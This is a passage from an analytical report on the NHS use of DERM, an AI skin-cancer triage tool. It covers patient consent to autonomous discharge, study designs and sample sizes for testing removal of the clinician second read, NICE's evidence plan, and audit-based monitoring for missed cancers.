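Under data protection law, explicit consent is one of the conditions that can make the automated decision lawful. Consent also matters in negligence law, which requires clinicians to tell patients about the risks that matter to them and about reasonable alternatives. The Supreme Court set out this duty in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a case about childbirth. No court appears to have applied it to AI triage, but most people would want to know that no clinician will look at their photograph and that a dermatologist could look at it instead.

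A signature that only allows staff to take photographs would not meet the ICO's standard for explicit consent. The patient must agree to the automated decision separately and in clear words, after the hospital has explained how the software reaches its result and what could follow. For DERM, the form should explain that:

- software alone may end the urgent referral
- it misses a small share of cancers
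- the patient can ask for a person to review the decision

Some official information for NHS patients still describes the older arrangement. NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence* states, "Decisions will not be made by the AI system," and treats patients' consent as implied. The companion advice for staff, *Artificial intelligence guidance for IG professionals* (IG is information governance), last edited in May 2026, shows how to explain AI with a skin cancer example in which a clinician makes the final decision. That is wrong for a patient whom DERM discharges autonomously at Chelsea and Westminster. A trust that drops the second read needs to replace any leaflet with similar wording, because a patient who relied on it would not have given informed consent. NHS England's template form and leaflets for DERM are a better starting point.

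Consent must also be freely given. Almost every patient agreed to autonomous assessment at the trust whose figures NHS England gave NICE, but patients may feel they have little choice if the alternative is a wait of several weeks. The choice would be freer if they could have a dermatologist read the same photographs. The high acceptance rate would also make it hard for a patient to sue over poor information, because they would have to persuade a court that they would have refused when almost nobody else did.

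Some patients cannot give explicit consent, for example because of advanced dementia. Skin cancer is most common in older people, so a trust will see such patients regularly. The trust can look for another legal basis for the automated decision, but having a dermatologist review their photographs is simpler.

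## What studies would settle safety and effectiveness

No study appears to have compared patients whose benign result was checked by a clinician with similar patients whose result was issued without a check. Most studies of DERM compare it with dermatologists, and equal accuracy would not settle whether a clinician also needs to check its results.

Four kinds of study could provide evidence on dropping the review:

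| Design | Outcome | Follow-up | Main bias | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired accuracy study | Cancers missed by DERM and by an independent reader | Biopsy results, then at least a year for lesions that both clear | Cancers that both miss | Good |
| Registry linkage | Skin cancers diagnosed after discharge | Two to three years | New cancers mistaken for missed ones | Good, once researchers have data approvals |
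| Randomised trial | Late diagnoses and their stage, with and without review | Two to three years | Readers may be more careful during a trial | Possible, but large and slow |
| Random audit | Cancers among a sample of discharges | Weeks, repeated indefinitely | Cancers that the auditor also misses | Good if hospitals pool their samples |

### How little a clean record proves

In the study by Thomas and colleagues, clinicians found no cancers among the 1,783 cases that the newer version of DERM proposed to discharge. When there are no events, dividing three by the number of cases gives an approximate upper limit for the true rate, in this case 0.17%. If the true rate were higher, clinicians would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a cancer.

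A rate of 0.17% could still mean about 330 missed cancers a year. NHS England expects DERM to take around 30% of cases off a pathway with 650,000 referrals a year, which would be 195,000 discharges.

The limit also accounts only for chance. Hospital dermatologists assessed 734 of the 1,783 cases, but the only check on the other 1,049 was the second reader's opinion. Anderson and colleagues suspected that biopsy results were missing too. The four-site evaluation found a cancer in 0.33% of proposed discharges, twice the supposed limit. More cases would lower the limit but would not correct for missing results.

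### A paired study of DERM and dermatologists

In a paired study, DERM and a dermatologist assess the same lesions, and the dermatologist doesn't see DERM's label. The Chelsea and Westminster trial did this, but it included only 67 cancers.

Suppose dermatologists have a sensitivity of 95% and researchers want to show that DERM's is no more than two percentage points lower. With separate groups of patients, a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success if the two are equally good, the number of cancers needed in each group is:

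(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,470

The first two numbers come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. The 0.95 and 0.05 are the shares of cancers caught and missed, and the 0.02 is the margin. If 6% of lesions are cancers, each group needs about 24,500 lesions.

A paired study needs only one group, and may need fewer lesions because DERM and the dermatologist probably miss some of the same cancers. If each also missed half of the cancers the other missed, about 770 cancers would be enough, which would take about 12,900 lesions.

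The two-point margin is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. If DERM assessed three-quarters of England's urgent referrals, a two-point difference would amount to nearly 600 cancers a year. Halving the margin would require a sample four times as large.

A study of melanoma alone would need far more lesions, because its precision depends on the number of cancers and most lesions contribute none:

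| Cancer studied | Share of lesions | Lesions needed for 1,470 cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Any skin cancer | 6% | 24,500 |
| Melanoma | 2.5% | 59,000 |
| Invasive melanoma | 1.2% | 127,000 |

The melanoma share comes from Edge Health's report for NHS England, and the invasive share comes from the company's recent data. On these figures, a study large enough to assess all skin cancers together would include only about 610 melanomas, so the overall result could be reassuring even if the AI were weak at detecting melanoma.

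DERM assessed about 118,000 lesions in 2025, so its existing sites could supply 24,500 for a study in under three months. Independent readings at £17 each would cost about £417,000.

The study could also estimate the share of DERM's missed cancers that a reader would catch, which is more relevant to deciding whether to drop the review. But if DERM missed 2.3% of 1,470 cancers, there would be only 34 misses to examine. If readers caught 20 of them, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 74%. Readers might also be more alert than usual, because they would see ordinary referrals instead of a queue that DERM had already labelled benign.

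The main weakness would still be verification bias. Researchers could examine a random sample of the patients whom DERM and the dermatologist both cleared, but few of them would have cancer. If one in 200 did, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five. Following all the cleared patients through medical records would be more informative.

### Following discharged patients through the cancer registry

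England's National Cancer Registration and Analysis Service records cancers wherever patients are diagnosed. If researchers linked every discharged patient's records to it, they could find cancers that were unknown to the original hospital. The stage at diagnosis would also indicate whether the delay had mattered.

Returning patients in Edge Health's data came back after 16 months on average, so researchers should follow discharged patients for at least two years, and preferably three. The first patients Chelsea and Westminster discharged autonomously will reach two years in March 2027, 14 months before NICE's evidence period ends.

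Some discharged patients will develop new skin cancers unrelated to the lesion DERM assessed, which makes it hard to count the cancers DERM missed. Suppose a hospital discharges 100,000 people, 500 of them with a missed cancer, and one in 200 of the whole group develops a new skin cancer each year. After two years there would be about 1,000 new cancers, and counting them all as errors would raise DERM's apparent misses from 500 to about 1,500.

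Researchers could separate many of these by comparing the site of the cancer with the original photograph. They would also need a comparison group, ideally similar patients whom dermatologists had discharged based on images. Comparisons between hospitals could still be biased, because those that drop clinician review may have better photographers or healthier patients.

Registry research on skin cancer is feasible. In *Ethnicity and the epidemiology of skin cancer incidence*, Ahmed, van Bodegraven and colleagues studied cases across England from 2013 to 2020. They also called for better recording of ethnicity, so registry data may be weakest for the patients NICE most wants evidence about. Registry statistics often count only a patient's first squamous or basal cell carcinoma, so researchers would need individual pathology reports to find later ones.

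### A trial with and without the second read

A randomised trial would answer the question most directly. When DERM labelled a lesion benign, a computer would randomly assign the patient to a second read by a clinician or to immediate discharge. Skin Analytics' platform can already send patients with darker skin to a clinician, so sending a random half of the others should be technically simple.

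Researchers would then use the registry to count cancers diagnosed after discharge. Suppose that five in every 1,000 patients with a benign label have cancer and that the second reader catches three of them. Late diagnoses would then number five per 1,000 without the second reader and two per 1,000 with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual two-sided 5% test, the trial would need about 6,100 patients in each group. If ten new cancers per 1,000 also appeared in each group and researchers couldn't tell them from missed ones, the trial would need about 23,200 in each.

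Such a trial is unlikely to show that dropping the review makes no difference. Second readers catch two or three of every 100 known cancers, so the expected loss is at or beyond a two-point margin, and a larger trial would only measure it more precisely. A study of how much harm the late diagnoses do would be more useful.

That requires a rarer outcome, such as melanomas that have spread by the time they are found. If dropping the review raised these from three to seven per 10,000 benign labels, the trial would need about 49,000 patients in each group. At 2025 volumes, that is nearly two years of all DERM's benign labels in the NHS. Deaths would be rarer still, so researchers would probably have to estimate them from the stage at diagnosis.

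To test whether dropping the second read shortens waits, researchers would have to randomise hospitals rather than patients, because the time saved on one group of patients would benefit everyone at the hospital. In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts with the second read and drops it on a randomly chosen date, so researchers can separate the effect of dropping it from national trends. This fits NHS England's advice that new sites should consider starting with a second read. The 18 trusts in the South East could take part, but any trust that chooses its own date can't be randomised.

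Comparing missed cancers between hospitals would be unreliable because differences in their patients and staff can be larger than the effect of the second read. A good trial could randomise hospitals to measure waits and, at those still using the second read, randomise patients to measure safety.

Some clinicians may object to a trial that withholds a check that finds cancers, although NHS hospitals already differ on whether they do it. The trial would only assign by chance what now depends on local preference, and patients who wanted a clinician's review could decline to take part. Time is a bigger obstacle, because a trial that began in 2027, recruited for two years and followed patients for two more would finish in 2031, three years after NICE's evidence period ends.

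### What NICE's plan tests

The original version of NICE's evidence generation plan, from May 2025, came closer to this. NICE preferred well-run randomised trials for comparing effects and suggested a stepped-wedge design for studying how DERM changed services. It also asked for a paired accuracy study, with an expert panel or long-term follow-up as the reference standard. Hospitals would compare DERM's diagnoses with dermatologists' opinions, and ideally with final outcomes, before testing "fully autonomous use".

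The March 2026 version drops all of this. NICE now describes studies that compare services using DERM with teledermatology services that don't, or that compare one service before and after it adopts DERM. A future recommendation requires evidence of DERM's effect on the pathway and of its accuracy in black or brown skin. NICE has also changed its description of the evidence comparing DERM's accuracy with teledermatology's from "limited" to "good indirect evidence".

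The plan therefore mainly compares DERM with teledermatology rather than testing the removal of the second read. NICE wants data from services with and without the second read, and its supporting evidence includes separate accuracy figures for each. But a hospital could provide all the listed data without fairly comparing the two. The plan lists the cancer registry as a possible source but does not include a count of cancers diagnosed after discharge or set a follow-up period.

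One suggested measure, a before-and-after comparison of how many referrals lead to a cancer diagnosis, could hide missed cancers. A trust with 5,000 referrals a year would expect about 300 cancers, and chance alone could move that number by 34 in either direction. If dropping the review meant missing seven or eight of them, nobody would notice, because the lower count would look like a slightly healthier group of patients.

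NICE's question about patients with black or brown skin is easier to settle. If DERM caught 59 out of 59 cancers in these patients, researchers could be 95% confident that its sensitivity was above 95%. At the cancer rate in the company's 2024 figures, they would need to assess about 4,300 lesions to find 59 cancers. If DERM missed one cancer, they would need 93 cancers to reach the same confidence.

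### The studies under way

The main study is REAL-DERM, which NHS England commissioned in response to NICE's recommendation. According to Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *REAL-DERM*, researchers will use routine records from at least 200,000 adults at up to 16 trusts, half of them using DERM. They will compare four pathways:

- autonomous DERM
- DERM triage, in which the software's result helps decide between discharge and a remote review of the images
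- teledermatology without DERM
- direct referral to a specialist without DERM

NHS and university researchers will analyse the results independently of Skin Analytics. This independence and the study's size would make its evidence much stronger than most existing evidence on DERM. The study was still being set up in mid-2026.

REAL-DERM can test the effect of a second read if a clinician checks every benign label on the "DERM triage" pathway, because researchers can then compare that pathway with autonomous use. If the clinician sees only the cases that DERM refers, neither pathway has a second read, and the study can't measure its effect.

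If the pathways do differ in this way and each has 50,000 patients, DERM would label about 18,000 lesions benign on each, at the rates seen in the four-site evaluation. That is more than the 6,100 needed if researchers can recognise missed cancers, but fewer than the 23,200 needed if they can't. But each pathway would have only about four trusts, and they would not have been assigned at random, so one trust with unusually careful photographers could change the result. The length of follow-up matters as much as the number of patients, and Southampton Clinical Trials Unit does not state it.

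REAL-DERM should provide better evidence on skin colour. If 3.5% to 8% of its DERM patients have type 5 or 6 skin, it would include roughly 40 to 85 cancers in this group.

A smaller study, the Health Research Authority's *DERM-011 Precision study*, tests whether the person taking the photograph affects the result. Three people photograph each lesion three times with each of three sets of equipment, and also take three deliberately poor pictures, for a total of 30 images. This could show how often a benign label depends on who took the photograph, but the results do not affect anyone's care. No registered trial appears to randomise patients or hospitals to triage with or without a second read.

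### Monitoring after the check ends

Manufacturers must monitor a medical device for as long as it is in use, but the rules don't prescribe how to look for missed cancers. Skin Analytics says the independent body that issued its European certificate reviews its safety reports. Those reports depend on someone finding errors, and at present second readers find most of them.

Without second readers to check its benign labels, DERM's measured sensitivity would rise even if it were no more accurate. In the company's recent data, DERM flagged about 9,426 of 9,643 known cancers, a sensitivity of 97.7%. If nobody had checked the benign labels, most of the other 217 would have been recorded as harmless lesions and left out of the count of known cancers, so measured sensitivity would have approached 100%. NICE suggests tracking how often clinicians disagree with DERM, but that rate can't be measured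 for benign labels that no clinician reviews.

A random audit could replace some of the lost information. In Edge Health's proposal for NHS England, dermatologists would regularly review 660 lesions that DERM had labelled benign. This sample would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the negative predictive value for melanoma from 99.8% to 99%.

The second column below shows the estimated effect of each fall on patients. The estimates assume that 2.5% of lesions are melanomas and that DERM labels 45.5% of all lesions benign, as at the four sites.

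| NPV falls to | Melanomas missed | Audit every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 37% | 109 days | 174 days | 280 days |
| 97% | 55% | 48 days | 74 days | 152 days |
| 96% | 73% | 45 days | 64 days | 122 days |

These would be disastrous failures. Discharging lesions at random would give an NPV of 97.5%, so in the last two rows the software is worse than chance. Even at 99%, DERM would be missing about 18% of melanomas. (The earlier figure of a third counted every lesion that DERM did not label melanoma, while the audit samples only benign labels.)

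Detection is slow in the simulation partly because the alarm threshold is too high. The alarm goes off only when the NPV is significantly below 99%, which takes 13 missed melanomas among the 660 lesions. At its usual accuracy, DERM would miss one or two. A threshold of five would almost always catch a fall in NPV to 98% at the next audit, with about a 1% risk of a false alarm each time.

A smaller decline would still be hard to detect. If DERM began to miss 10% of melanomas instead of about 4%, an audit of 660 lesions would have only a 29% chance of finding the five missed melanomas needed to trigger an alarm. An audit of 2,000 lesions, with the alarm set at nine missed melanomas, would have a 76% chance of triggering it.

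A typical DERM site could not supply that many. At 2025 volumes, it has about 2,100 benign labels a year, so three audits of 660 would cover more than 90% of them and save very little work compared with reviewing them all. If hospitals pooled their discharges, three audits of 2,000 would cover about 11% of the national total and cost about £102,000 a year in reading fees.

A national sample would reveal errors in the software but could easily miss a problem at one hospital, such as an unapproved lens, so each hospital would still need to check its own photographs and exclusions. At one of the three providers that Edge Health interviewed, dermatologists keep much of the second read: they look at the images of every benign lesion and check the patient's identity and the lesion's location against hospital records.

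Hospitals also need to agree in advance how they would respond to an alarm. Edge Health suggests more frequent sampling, a review of past discharges or, if there is serious concern, a temporary return to second reads for everyone. A hospital would need dermatologists available at short notice to do those second reads.

New versions of the software make monitoring more urgent, because a good record for one version is weak evidence about the next. Edge Health's data include 586 lesions assessed by DERM version 4.0.1, with no missed melanomas. At the usual rate, only about 15 of those lesions would have been melanomas, so the new version could miss almost one in five melanomas and still have produced this result. DERM's manufacturer could test each version before release on stored images of known cancers, including those that earlier versions missed. Hospitals could also run each new version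 alongside the old one without letting it affect patients, as NICE suggested for new sites in 2025.

DERM's accuracy can change even if the software stays the same, because hospitals may buy new phones, train new photographers or receive different kinds of referral. This problem is known as drift. A rise in rejected images or a sudden change in the share of benign labels would be an early warning. The company can measure both without a clinician, but neither would show whether DERM was missing more cancers.

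The last source of error data is patients who return with cancer. Thomas and colleagues report that the company has three dermatologists and an AI expert examine the original images and judge whether the cancer was already there, whether staff should have excluded the lesion, and whether the software was at fault. One provider told Edge Health that it would try six-month text messages like those Schofield proposed, but a patient whose melanoma looks unchanged may reply that all is well.
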